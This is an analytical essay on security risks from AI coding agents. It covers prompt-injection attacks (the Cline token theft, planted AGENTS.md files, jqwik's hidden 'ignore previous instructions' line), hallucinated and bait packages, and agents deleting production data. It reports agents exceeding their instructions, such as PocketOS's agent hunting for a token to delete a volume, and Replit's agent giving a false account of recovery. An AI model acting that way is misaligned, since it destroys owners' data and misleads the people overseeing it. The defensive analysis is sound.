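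Cline's developers had put some limits on the workflow. It could read the code and write to issues but couldn't change the code, and the only secret it held directly was a key for Anthropic's service. The shared cache made those limits useless. In *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account, Rizwan (2026) concludes that giving a model a shell while it processes untrusted text is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

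Khan tested the first two steps on a copy of the project, and Claude ran the install command in every attempt. npm 12, released five months after he published, would probably have blocked the install script. That would not have helped much, since a model that installs a package at a stranger's request might also run some other command at a stranger's request.

### How the token got out

Khan reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January. He tried three more times to reach the company, received only an automatic ticket number, and published on 9 February. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but deleted the wrong npm token. The npm page it used to check the work did not show the exposed token or any other active token. On 10 February, Khan passed on an anonymous email whose sender claimed to hold working credentials for Cline. Cline replied the next day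 that it had revoked all the old credentials.

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the live token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. It differed from the previous release only in a post-install script that installed OpenClaw, an assistant built on the agent pi. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later. StepSecurity, a security company cited by The Hacker News, counted roughly 4,000 downloads in that time, though scanners and mirrors probably account for some of them. Henrik Plate of Endor Labs rated the impact as low because OpenClaw is not malicious and the script did not start its background service. Cline's editor extension, which had far more users, was not affected.

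Cline is sure that the publisher used the token it had failed to revoke, but how the publisher got that token is less certain. Cline blames the triage flaw but describes no record of the theft, and SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed the method. Khan writes only that the publisher was "presumably" someone who had exploited the same flaw.

There is good circumstantial evidence. Khan found that Cline's nightly releases failed between 31 January and 3 February in a way typical of his own cache-tampering tool. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, searched an archive of GitHub activity and recovered a deleted issue from 28 January. Its title closely resembled the ones Khan had been trying in a public test project. The account that opened the issue closed it within five minutes and changed the title to "user error".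 The attack therefore began twelve days before Khan published his article, so the article can't have prompted it, although his test project may have.

Bargury has "high confidence" that this account stole the token and published the release. The recovered issue shows an attempted theft, and the failed releases suggest that it succeeded. But the attacker's files are gone, and nothing Bargury found links the account directly to the release three weeks later. He also dates the theft to the minute the issue was opened, 3:51 a.m. UTC. If the token was stolen through the nightly release, which runs at about 2 a.m. UTC, the theft must have happened later than that. Theft through the triage bot is still the most likely explanation.

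### Why there is no way to quote text for a model

The Nx attackers got in through workflow shell injection, an older flaw of this kind that involves no model. A GitHub workflow can contain shell commands with placeholders, for instance for the title of an issue, and GitHub fills these in before it passes the command to the shell. If the title contains characters that end one command and start another, the shell runs the rest of the title as a command.

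Attackers still target ordinary workflows. According to Bargury, the account that opened the Cline issue had tried the same trick with a branch name a day earlier, on a project that the software company New Relic had set up for bug hunters. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched GitHub for hidden text aimed at AI agents and found 43 attacks in issues and proposed changes. They set aside another 30 payloads meant for ordinary workflows. There are surely more, since they weren't looking for those.

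The older flaw can be fixed, though, if the workflow's author stores the title in a variable and refers to that variable inside quotation marks. The shell works out where each command begins and ends before it looks up the title, and it does not check the title for commands afterward, so it treats the whole title as one piece of text. Putting quotation marks around the placeholder instead is not enough, because the title could contain a quotation mark of its own. The protection comes from the rules of the shell's language, so it also covers titles that nobody has thought of yet.

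As Willison pointed out, a model receives trusted instructions and untrusted material as one text, which it processes as a sequence of tokens, or short pieces of text. It has no step that separates the two. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem architectural. Letting an agent read a text can therefore amount to letting the text's author run commands.

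The harness can put markers around the issue and tell the model to treat everything between them as data. Nakibly and Babo did this for the models that sorted their findings, since those models were reading attackers' text. This probably helps, but the markers are just more tokens. The model learned in training how much weight to give them, and an attacker can write markers too. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a public competition in which people attacked AI agents with planted text. Fake markers and formatting were among the three most successful strategies against both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

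Even perfect separation would not solve the problem, because an agent has to act on some untrusted text to be useful. If a stranger reports that a program crashes with a certain option, the sensible response is to run it with that option. Nakibly and Babo describe a small game bot whose owner lets a coding agent build the features that players request. One player asked for a new command and added that it should secretly award the player a million points. The request had the same form as any other, and the agent was supposed to follow players' requests. A shell, by contrast, never needs to run an issue title as a command, so it can safely treat every title as plain text.

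Filters have the same difficulty. After removing text from projects' own templates, Nakibly and Babo hand-reviewed the remaining 1,019 items that a fairly strong model had labeled as attacks, and agreed with only 32 of the labels. Another 101 were notes that projects had written to coordinate their own agents, which often sound like an attacker's orders. The model had also mislabeled 11 of the 43 real attacks as attempts to influence an agent's wording. A harness that blocked everything the model labeled an attack would mostly have blocked legitimate text and still let some attacks through.

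The dependable protections are therefore outside the model. Khan advised Cline to take away the triage bot's shell but still let it read files and reply to issues. A hijacked bot could then post a misleading comment or apply the wrong label, but it couldn't install anything. Labels can matter too. In one Microsoft project, an issue contained a forged note meant to make the triage bot let it pass a security check. Cline instead removed the bot, and says any future automation will be read-only and have no shell.

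### The file in the Downloads folder

In October 2026, Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* reported that Forever Security, a company that monitors coding agents, had found a file named AGENTS.md in a customer's Downloads folder. The file looked like a long set of engineering guidelines, but it included an instruction to install function-color, an npm package from a malicious campaign that had gone unnoticed for about two years. Forever's software stopped the installation. Nobody knows how the file got there, but the researchers, Gal Weizman and Omer Samet, point out that a website can save a file to Downloads without the user clicking anything or giving permission.

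AGENTS.md is one of the instruction files that agents follow by design, so here the model did not mistake data for instructions. Codex follows them only in folders it trusts, but Downloads counts as trusted once the user has worked there. When the researchers opened Codex in a Downloads folder containing the file and gave it any task, it changed its own settings and then installed the package in more than 90 percent of attempts. The changed settings applied to the whole computer, so every later Codex session would run the attacker's command, whichever project the user opened. In most tests the researchers replaced the package with a harmless program that opened the calculator, and they ran the real one only once, on an isolated virtual machine.

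The file was 13 kilobytes long, and the length seems to have mattered. The researchers found that agents refused a short request to install the package but followed the same request when it was buried in pages of dull engineering advice.

Claude Code was much harder to fool, according to the researchers, and a different attack worked on it. They wrote a CLAUDE.md file instructing Claude Code to save a small change to its settings. They presented the change as a company's internal gateway, but it sent Claude Code's traffic to a server they controlled. Claude made the change about half the time. The traffic included the user's login token, which the researchers used to take over the account. In about a fifth of tests, they could also run code on the machine during the same session. Anthropic had already stopped projects from using their settings files to redirect traffic, so this attack apparently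 got the model to set up the redirect instead.

Because the attacks differed, the 90 and 50 percent figures don't show how much safer one product is than the other. Help Net Security's article doesn't give the number of tests, the models involved or whether a person approved the change to Claude Code's settings. But other researchers have found the same weakness. In *AutoRedClaw* (2026), an automated test of agents, malicious instruction files succeeded in more than 60 percent of cases against Codex with GPT-5.4 and in fewer than 40 percent against Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5.

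Weizman and Samet excuse OpenAI and Anthropic too easily when they argue that the companies have nothing to patch. In their view, an agent that obeys the instruction file in its folder is working as intended, just as a browser is when it displays a phishing page. But operating systems already mark files that arrive from the web so that they can ask the user before running a downloaded program. A harness could check for that mark and ask before it gives the model a downloaded instruction file. People might approve the file anyway, but they would have a chance to refuse it. The harness could also block the model from editing the harness's settings.

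It is unclear how common the danger is. Forever found one such file. The company says about half its customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder, but those customers had bought software for monitoring agents, so they probably use agents more than most people do.

The case is unusual because the attacker didn't need prior access to the machine. A website that drops a text file can't run anything by itself. NVIDIA's security testers described an attack on Codex that also relied on AGENTS.md, but that attack required installing a malicious package first. An attacker whose package is installed can already run code, so the agent adds about as little as it did for the Nx attackers.

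### An order to delete code

Agents also refuse commands in strangers' text. On 25 May 2026, the maintainer of jqwik, a Java library for testing programs, released version 1.10.0 with a message aimed at AI agents. Whenever the tests ran, the library printed a line telling the reader to ignore previous instructions and delete all jqwik tests and code. It then printed control characters that erase the line from a terminal, so a person watching the tests would not see it. An agent would still receive the line because it gets the raw output. According to Snyk's *Protestware by open source maintainer to hinder agentic coding* (2026), nothing was "compromised in the usual sense", because the maintainer had written the line on purpose.

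He considers generative AI unethical. According to *Protestware for coding agents* (2026), his release notes strongly discouraged using the new version with coding agents, and he called the line "openly communicated resistance". A user discovered the line two days after the release. Ramon Batllet, the developer who raised it on GitHub, objected to the method rather than the protest. TechSpot quotes him as saying that the results for someone with a "less-robust agent" could have ranged from inconvenient to severe. Batllet also reported that Claude had spotted the line. The AI Now Institute, a research organization, also writes that Claude Code detected the instruction and stopped, but that other agents did not.

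This instruction was very crude, so Claude's refusal shows little more than that it resists obvious attacks. The episode also gives some support to the worst-case claim, because ordinary code could have done the deleting, as it could have in place of the prompt planted in Amazon Q. In 2022 the maintainer of another package, node-ipc, did use code to overwrite files on computers with Russian and Belarusian internet addresses. By addressing agents instead, the jqwik maintainer could target only people who use them. Security scanners also had nothing to find, because they look for suspicious file changes and network connections, not printed sentences.

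### How often agents obey

Measurements have improved a great deal since 2025. That year, Liu and colleagues gave poisoned coding-rule files to Cursor and GitHub Copilot, running models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the attacks succeeded between 41 and 84 percent of the time.

The competition that Dziemian and colleagues analyzed covered 13 models, most of them from late 2025. The security company Gray Swan AI ran it with help from government institutes and several AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, so it was not wholly independent of the companies whose models it tested. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to get a model to carry out a particular harmful action by writing text in one place that an agent would read, such as a comment in a file. In nearly all the scenarios, the model's final reply also had to conceal the action.

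Nakibly and Babo tested five models offline on the 43 real attacks they had found on GitHub. *AutoRedClaw* also measured ordinary injections, which don't depend on an instruction file. The table shows these results alongside those from the test Anthropic commissioned of Claude Code's auto mode.

| Who ran the test | What they tested | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs, for Anthropic | Anthropic's three newest models in auto mode | 0 of 720 |
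| Nakibly and Babo | 43 real attacks, on five models | None on four models, 19% on a small, fast one |
| Dziemian and colleagues | 13 models, coding tasks only | 2.51% of attempts |
| *AutoRedClaw* | Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 | 16.7% |
| *AutoRedClaw* | Codex with GPT-5.4 | 23.3% |

Part of Claude Code's advantage in *AutoRedClaw* came with a lower task completion rate. Under attack, it completed only 36.7 percent of the tasks the user had asked for, compared with 70 percent for Codex.

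The user's request also makes a difference. *Beyond the Payload* (2026), an experiment with poisoned projects, found that agents were most likely to carry out the attack, and least likely to warn about it, when the user had asked them to run the project's tests. The pattern held for every combination of agent and model tested, with Claude Code and Sonnet 4.6 the most resistant throughout. Perhaps an unexpected command stands out less when the user has already asked the agent to run commands.

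None of these percentages is the chance that a determined attacker gets through. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most resistant model in the competition, with an overall attack success rate of 0.5 percent, but Cline's triage bot used the same model and followed the instructions in Khan's title every time he tried. The competition counted every attempt, including the clumsy ones, whereas an attacker who finds wording that works can reuse it. When the organizers repeated attacks that had beaten Anthropic's or OpenAI's models, the attacks worked again at least half the time. Even at 0.5 percent per attempt, an attacker who tries 140 different texts has about an even chance that at least one will work, provided the attempts are independent.

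Trajectory Labs' result, zero successes in 720 attempts, is the best anyone has reported. If all the attempts were independent, the true success rate would be below about 0.4 percent, with 95 percent confidence. But the testers repeated 72 scenarios, and a model that resists an attack once will usually resist it again. If only the number of scenarios counts, the upper limit rises to about 4 percent. The AI Now Institute has since shown that Claude Code in auto mode and Codex in a similar mode can be made to run a malicious program hidden in a library when a user asks them to check it for security problems.

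### Who meets an attack

The risk also depends on how often an agent reads hostile text. Nakibly and Babo searched 142.7 million issues, proposed changes and comments, most of them from June to September 2026, for text that GitHub hides from people but passes on to agents. The 43 attacks they found come to about one in 3.3 million items. A developer's agent that reads 10,000 randomly chosen items in a year has about a 0.3 percent chance of reading one of these attacks. If it uses the small model that obeyed 19 percent of them, its chance of being hijacked this way is about 0.06 percent. This very small *q*, the chance of a harm that comes through the agent, supports the added-risk claim.

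But attackers don't choose projects at random. Nineteen of the 43 attacks were aimed at projects belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or the software company Elastic. More than half addressed a particular agent that the project ran, and nine named that agent's real tools or output fields, so the attackers must have studied the workflow first. Google's Gemini CLI project received four of the attacks. One of them looked like an ordinary bug report to a person, but hidden text told the project's bot to copy an access token to a place where it might leak. If a bot obeyed each of four such attacks with a probability of 19 percent, an attacker would have about a 57 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The same model is therefore nearly harmless on one developer's laptop and reckless as a triage bot for a famous project. (Some of the attackers may have been researchers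 or bounty hunters. Most had GitHub accounts that were years old.)

The census also misses attacks. It left out text that people can see, including titles, so it would not have counted the issue that probably led to the Cline theft. It does not cover web pages either, and the file in the Downloads folder may have come from one.

The tampered Cline release installed OpenClaw through an ordinary post-install script, which would have worked the same whether or not an agent was running on the user's machine. A triage bot like this one raises *p*, the risk from strangers' packages, for everyone who installs a package whose maintainers use such a bot, including developers who refuse to use agents themselves.

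If the token did leak through the triage bot, the Cline release would not have happened without an agent, unless the attacker had found another way into the workflows. A careless shell command in a workflow would also have let the attacker in, as one did in the Nx attack, but Cline could have fixed that by storing the title in a variable and quoting it. The AGENTS.md file would have done nothing on a computer without a coding agent, even if the owner had read it.

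## How often agents choose and install packages

If a coding agent installs more packages than its owner would have, it raises *p*, the yearly risk from strangers' packages. This is true even if the agent is as careful as its owner and never obeys instructions in a stranger's text.

### Small chances over many installs

Let *b* be the chance that a single install brings in something harmful, and let *n* be the number of installs in a year. One install goes well with probability 1 − *b*. If the installs are independent, they all go well with probability (1 − *b*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one bad install is

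*p* = 1 − (1 − *b*)ⁿ

In an invented example, one install in 20,000 is harmful. A developer who makes 500 installs a year has about a 2.5 percent chance of at least one harmful install. If an agent makes 5,000 installs a year for the same developer, the chance is about 22 percent. If the agent also refuses nine in ten harmful packages, the rate of harmful installs falls to one in 200,000 and the chance drops back to about 2.5 percent.

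To keep the risk the same, an agent that multiplies the number of installs by *k* therefore has to catch a share 1 − 1/*k* of the bad packages its owner would have let through. That share is half for twice as many installs and nine tenths for ten times as many. In tests by Bagmar and Saraf, agents caught nearly every obvious misspelling but usually missed an untrusted package source, so whether an agent catches enough depends partly on the attacker's method.

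The formula misleads if *n* counts every install command. A project with a lock file gets the same versions each time, so once the first install has gone well, another thousand add almost nothing. (An agent that starts each task in a fresh container may well reinstall everything for every task.)

Without a lock file, a repeated install can bring in a newer, malicious version, but the extra risk soon levels off as installs become more frequent. According to Safety's *"Shai-Hulud" NPM attack runs malicious GitHub Action*, some packages infected by the worm stayed available for six or seven hours. If a hijacked release stays up for six hours, a developer who fetches the newest version once a day has a 25 percent chance of getting it. Four evenly spaced fetches a day make it certain, so fetching more often adds no further risk from that release.

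Different packages aren't fully independent either, because one attack can compromise hundreds of them at once. Someone who installs 50 packages probably gets no bad ones on an ordinary day but may get several during such an attack. This clustering makes the chance of at least one bad install lower than the formula gives for the same average rate.

So *n* should count new exposures, meaning packages or versions the developer hasn't installed before. The 22 percent figure applies only to an agent that installs roughly 5,000 of these a year.

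### How much more agents do

Nobody seems to have published a direct count of the packages that agents install. Registries record downloads, but those records don't show whether a person, a server or an agent requested them. Download counts are also hard to interpret because a single automated pipeline can produce thousands of installs. Amplifying's *npm downloads*, which charts the command-line versions of coding agents, shows daily installs of Codex jumping from about 1 million to between 13 and 46 million in early May 2026, then falling back after a week. In Probabl's *Data deep dive #1*, downloads of ten popular Python libraries grew faster after coding agents arrived, but many other things also changed in those years.

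Monperrus (2026), in *Practical Agentic Software Supply Chain Security*, says that an agent may run dozens of shell commands per task with nobody reviewing each one. That sounds right, but the estimate covers all shell commands, most of which install nothing.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement of how much more work developers do with agents. The study followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests (proposed changes to the code) per engineer. Active developers each opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

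AI use doesn't explain all of that rise. When He et al. compared each developer with coworkers in the same month, their cautious estimate of the gain was 1.46 times. They consider the company unusually favorable for AI tools because it paid for unlimited use, so other companies would probably see a smaller gain.

If new installs had grown in step with pull requests, the developer in the invented example would go from 500 a year to between 730 and 1,045, far less than a tenfold increase. The yearly chance of harm would rise from 2.5 percent to between 3.6 and 5.1 percent. To offset this added risk, the agent would have to catch between a third and a half of the bad packages its owner would have missed.

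The real ratio could be higher or lower. Most pull requests don't add a package. He and colleagues group dependency updates with tests, documentation and cleanup. That group grew about as fast as pull requests overall, but they don't report dependency updates separately. On the other hand, spending on Claude Code per pull request rose more than tenfold between July 2025 and April 2026. An agent that makes several attempts at a task may install packages it later discards. Those packages never appear in a pull request, although their code may already have run.

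The share of pull requests that a human reviewed also fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. A reviewer who spots a strange package name can protect colleagues and the company's servers, but the developer whose agent installed the package has already taken the risk.

### What agents choose

*Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) studied 117,062 dependency changes in pull requests to popular GitHub projects. It checked each added or updated package against the security flaws that were public when the pull request was opened.

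| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 6,618 |
| Packages added or updated | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Versions with a known flaw | 924 (2.46%) | 659 (1.64%) |
| Changes that removed a known flaw | 826 | 1,975 |

Agents chose a flawed version about one and a half times as often as people did. A safe version already existed in 86.58 percent of the cases where agents chose a flawed one. Overall, the agents introduced 98 more flaws than they fixed, while the people fixed 1,316 more than they introduced.

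People added or updated about six packages per pull request and agents about one, so people introduced more flawed versions overall, about ten per hundred pull requests compared with about three for agents. The two groups may have been doing very different work, and Singla and colleagues offer the human figures only as context. Their data support the claim that an agent's average choice is somewhat worse, but not that agents make more choices, at least in the changes they propose.

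A version with a known flaw is less dangerous than a malicious package, though. The flawed versions that agents chose also tended to be old. In 36.8 percent of the agents' cases, the fix required a new major version, which may break the program, compared with 12.9 percent for people. An agent that requests an exact old version will at least avoid a newly hijacked release.

*A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) used the same collection of agents' pull requests and concluded that agents rarely add packages. Only 1.3 percent of 26,760 pull requests added any. They added 2,128 packages in total, three quarters of them with a stated version. Singla and colleagues counted about 24,000 additions. Twist and Zhang covered only four languages and skipped lock files, which may explain part of the gap. They also found new dependencies in only 9 of 7,480 TypeScript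 pull requests, which looks implausibly low because TypeScript projects rely heavily on outside packages. Both teams searched the changes for text patterns, which can miss additions or count them twice, so the number of packages agents add is uncertain by roughly a factor of ten.

The owner's instructions also affect how many packages an agent chooses. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents wrote 400 web applications, some of them under extra security instructions. The instructions roughly halved the serious problems in the applications' own code. But the agents apparently treated them as features to build, and declared 2.2 times as many packages. Serious warnings about those packages rose by a factor of 1.79, although the number of warnings per package didn't increase.

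### Names that models invent

Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can register the invented name and wait for someone to install it, a trick known as slopsquatting. Aikido, a security company, describes an early test by a researcher named Lanyado, who uploaded an empty package under a name that models kept suggesting. The package got more than 30,000 downloads in three months. Alibaba had copied the install command into the README of one of its public projects.

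In a 2025 USENIX Security paper, Spracklen and colleagues measured how often models name packages that don't exist. They collected 576,000 pieces of code from 16 models released in 2023 and 2024. The commercial models invented 5.2 percent of the packages they named, and the open-source models invented 21.7 percent. In total, the models invented 205,474 different names.

The rates have since converged. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) asked five newer models, released between October 2025 and March 2026, the same questions and checked every package name against the live registries. Between 3.6 and 5.0 percent of the packages they mentioned didn't exist. DeepSeek's open model was no worse than the commercial ones. All five models invented 104 of the same names, so an attacker who registers one could reach users of four different companies' models.

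An invented package name does no harm until someone registers it. Churilov found that within about six months, strangers had registered 25 of the 2,282 names his models had invented, and one of the 25 is known to have carried malware. His list of the 104 shared names had accidentally become public, so he could test whether publishing such names attracts attackers. Strangers had registered 1 of those 104 names and 24 of the other 2,178, about 1% of each group, but a sample this small could only show a large effect.

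These figures give a rough estimate of *b* for this one route. If about 4.4 percent of mentions are of invented names, and one invented name in 2,282 holds malware, then about one mention in 50,000 points to a name that attackers used in those six months. The true figure could be higher, because Churilov didn't inspect the contents of most of the registered packages, and attackers can pick the names that models repeat most. He also found at least 23 suggested names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

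The figure could also be lower for an agent. Churilov tested models that only answered questions, whereas an agent that tries to install a missing package gets an error and can look for the right one. An agent can also check that a package exists before installing it, but this protects less than it seems to, because an invented name may already be in use. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half of the names invented by small models running on the user's own computer already existed on PyPI, as poor-quality placeholders or lookalikes of real packages. Those models invented names mostly when the request was designed to tempt them, and seldom on routine tasks.

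### One invention in 237 repositories

Once someone writes down an invented package name, other agents can pick it up. Eriksen, who works for Aikido, traces how this happened with "react-codeshift" in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*. Eriksen believes a model blended the names of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod. In October 2025 someone added 47 model-written "skills", text files that teach an agent how to do a task, to a public repository. At least two of them told the agent to run react-codeshift with npx, a command that npm's block on install scripts doesn't cover.

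By January 2026, the command was in 237 repositories. Nearly all were copies of the original, about a hundred of them in the same place. One user had put it into more than 30 of his own projects, and there was a Japanese translation. Eriksen registered the name on 14 January with a harmless empty package. It had about 74 downloads on the first day, which is normal because automated scanners and mirrors download every new package. After that it had between one and four a day, whereas a package nobody wanted would have had none.

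Eriksen thinks these downloads came from agents following the skill files. That is likely, though the download counts would also include people who copied the command. The 237 repositories produced only a handful of downloads a day, and nobody was harmed. All 237 copies came from one mistake, so they are not 237 separate risks. But if an attacker had registered the name first, every download would have delivered the same malware.

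People also write down wrong package names. In *npx Confusion*, Eriksen describes following the instructions for MikroORM, a database tool, and finding that the package named in them had never existed. If someone had registered it, npx would have prompted him to install it, and he admits he would have said yes.

### Packages advertised to models

Attackers can write a package page that makes a model more likely to choose the package, instead of waiting for a model to invent a name. *Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026), written for the security company ReversingLabs, describes such a campaign. The company named it PromptMink and links it to the North Korean group Famous Chollima.

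The attackers published two layers of packages. The first was bait, such as a toolkit for launching cryptocurrency tokens, which partly worked as advertised and contained no malicious code. Each bait package listed many popular packages as dependencies, along with one or a few from the second layer, which stole secrets. When npm removed a second-layer package in October 2025, the attackers published the same code under a new name that day and made the bait depend on the new package, while the bait kept its reputation. Over seven months, ReversingLabs counted 60 packages and more than 300 versions.

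The malware at first collected files that often hold passwords and keys. Later versions also let the attackers log in remotely and copied whole projects. In one central package, the theft code was inside functions presented as validating data, so it didn't need an install script.

Pezo thinks the attackers were probably targeting agents. On the package pages, the attackers boast about how well each package does its job, which might persuade a model looking for a close match. An attacker can also test a page on the same model the victims use and rewrite it until the model recommends the package.

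In January 2026, a bot on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, wrote that it had used a bait package to create a cryptocurrency because the package had a function the bot needed. On 28 February, a commit co-authored by Claude Opus added the same package to an automated trading program, and the program's users risked losing their wallets.

This is weak evidence for Pezo's statement that the packages fooled agents more often than people. A co-author line shows that Claude helped with the commit, but not whether the model or the developer picked the package. Nobody counted the people who installed it by hand. In *Mapping The Contagious Trader Delivery Network*, Rizzo examined a wider campaign that includes PromptMink and found more than 50 malicious packages in over 100 GitHub repositories, which the attackers also promoted on social media. Such promotion is mostly aimed at people, so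 the attackers seem to have been targeting anyone who writes cryptocurrency software, with agents as one way to reach them.

### Machines that already install packages

Defenders of coding agents can point out that software has installed packages at machine speed for years. The build servers that run projects' automated pipelines fetch packages repeatedly, and other tools update dependencies automatically. According to Particle.news' *Sonatype Report Flags Industrialized Open‑Source Malware as Downloads Reach 9.8 Trillion*, which summarizes a report by the security company Sonatype, 86 percent of traffic to Maven Central, the main registry for Java packages, came from cloud providers, which suggests that automated builds were repeating the same downloads.

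A hijacked release of a package that a project already uses can be installed without any agent choosing it. SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud Strikes Again* describes an attack on 317 npm packages in which projects that accepted a range of versions picked up the poisoned ones automatically. Bagmar and Saraf add that projects often merge documentation changes automatically, and that their servers may then install altered dependencies before anyone has reviewed them.

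The reply is weaker for packages that are new to a project. A build server installs packages that someone has already listed, and most of its downloads repeat earlier ones. By the reasoning above, a server that runs 5,000 builds of the same locked project may face fewer new exposures than an agent that tries 50 unfamiliar packages. A server also doesn't search for packages to solve problems, so a persuasive package page can affect what it installs only if someone else chooses the package first.

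The risk also depends on where the package is installed. A build server often starts from a clean machine and holds only the credentials its owner gave it, while an agent on a laptop can read everything the laptop's owner can. The build server loses this advantage if it holds publishing tokens, as Cline's did.

Methods already used on build servers can limit the danger, though. A lock file and a one-day wait before installing new releases work the same way for a server, an agent or a person, and neither depends on anyone's judgment. They help less against an invented package name or a bait package, because the package may already have been on the registry for months.

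The developers hit by Mini Shai-Hulud would have received the poisoned releases from an ordinary install or update, even without an agent. The trading program's developer might have found the PromptMink bait package alone, since the attackers also advertised to people, but Claude contributed to the commit, so it is at least as likely that an agent chose the package. A person who copied the react-codeshift command would have downloaded the same package as an agent, though that name would probably never have been written down without a model.

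## Deleted data with no attacker

Most of the harms described so far needed an attacker, but programs also destroy data by mistake. An agent's mistake counts toward *q* just as a hijacking does. Scripts have long caused such accidents, and two of the best known were each caused by a single line of code.

### A stray space and an empty variable

In 2011, Bumblebee, a project that made a type of Nvidia graphics hardware work on Linux laptops, had an install script that was supposed to delete one folder. The line read:

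`rm -rf /usr /lib/nvidia-current/xorg/xorg`

The command deletes every folder listed after it without asking for confirmation. A mistaken space before "/lib" makes the shell treat the path as two folders to delete, and the first, /usr, holds most of the programs on a Linux system. Virtual Curiosities' *It Happened* quotes the bug report, whose writer had just reinstalled Linux and noted that removing the space would fix the problem. Bumblebee's author, Martin Juhl, told the project's mailing list in June that the mistake was made at the end of May and had affected at most a handful of people.

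Steam, the program people use to buy and run games from the company Valve, had a similar fault in a Linux script in 2015:

`rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*`

This line is meant to empty Steam's folder, whose location the script keeps in the variable STEAMROOT. If the variable is empty, the line tells the shell to delete everything on the machine. Permissions protect the system's files, but the user loses every file they own on any connected drive, according to bit-tech's *Steam for Linux hit by file-deletion bug*. The man who reported the bug had moved his Steam folder, and he lost the contents of the 3-terabyte external drive he used for backups. eTeknix's *Steam for Linux Bug Could Nuke Your Hard Drive* reports that Valve knew of a handful of victims and could not reproduce the fault. GamingOnLinux (2015) thought people were overreacting, since the deletion happened only after some fairly specific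 steps.

Such faults still occur. In *pydns deleted /usr/bin/* (2025), a Linux user describes how a Python library's setup script emptied the folder that holds the system's basic commands. It was late in the evening, and he hadn't read the output closely.

### Agents and live databases

Software companies usually keep production, the system their customers use, separate from the copies where developers test changes. Several accidents happened because an agent working on something else changed production.

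In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out the agent of Replit, an online programming service. He had declared a freeze on changes, but apparently only the model's compliance enforced it. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It then told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back, but he did and recovered the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent in development had deleted production data, and said the company was automatically separating development and production databases.

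The fullest first-hand account is Alexey Grigorev's *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (2026). Grigorev runs online courses and managed their servers with Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud systems from a written description. Terraform records what it has created in a state file. In February 2026, Grigorev had Claude Code use Terraform to set up a new website, but he had left the state file on his old computer. Without that file, Terraform had no record of the existing systems and started building everything again.

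Grigorev stopped it and asked Claude to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile he fetched the old state file, and Claude unpacked it over the current one without his noticing. Claude then said it would have Terraform destroy what Terraform had built, which would be "cleaner and simpler". Grigorev thought this was logical and let it go ahead. But the state file now described his live course platform. Terraform removed the platform's servers, network and automatic backups, along with the database holding two and a half years of students' work. AWS found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

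"This incident was my fault," he writes, and much of it was. He had put the new site into the same Terraform setup as the courses to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, although Claude had advised him to keep them apart. Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a small setup mistake on the new laptop, but that mistake only created some duplicate servers. The loss happened during the cleanup, because the state file had been swapped.

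In April 2026, an agent went further beyond its instructions. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Cursor's agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it found credentials that didn't match. Though nobody had asked it to delete anything, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. It searched for a token that would let it do so and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could also delete volumes. A single request wiped the production database in nine seconds, and the backups seemed to be gone too.

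Crane's customers had no record of who was arriving to collect cars. He restored a three-month-old copy of the data and helped his customers rebuild bookings from payment records and emails. Railway later recovered all of the data, according to the company's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

Railway confirms that the agent found a token on the machine and used it to delete the volume. Why it did so is less certain, because the explanation comes partly from the agent's "confession", in which it listed the rules it had broken. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advised readers to be skeptical of such details. That caution is reasonable, since Replit's agent had earlier given Lemkin a confident but false account of what he could recover.

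### Amazon's reply

In mid-December 2025, AWS engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes to a system that shows customers their spending. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and that the interruption lasted 13 hours. Employees said Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people operating them. The engineers also hadn't required a second person's approval, which such a change normally needs.

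Amazon replied the next day. It blamed a misconfigured role with broader permissions than it should have had, and called this "the same issue that could occur with any developer tool", whether or not the tool uses AI, or through manual action. It said the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customers had asked about it. Amazon did not mention the decision to delete and recreate anything.

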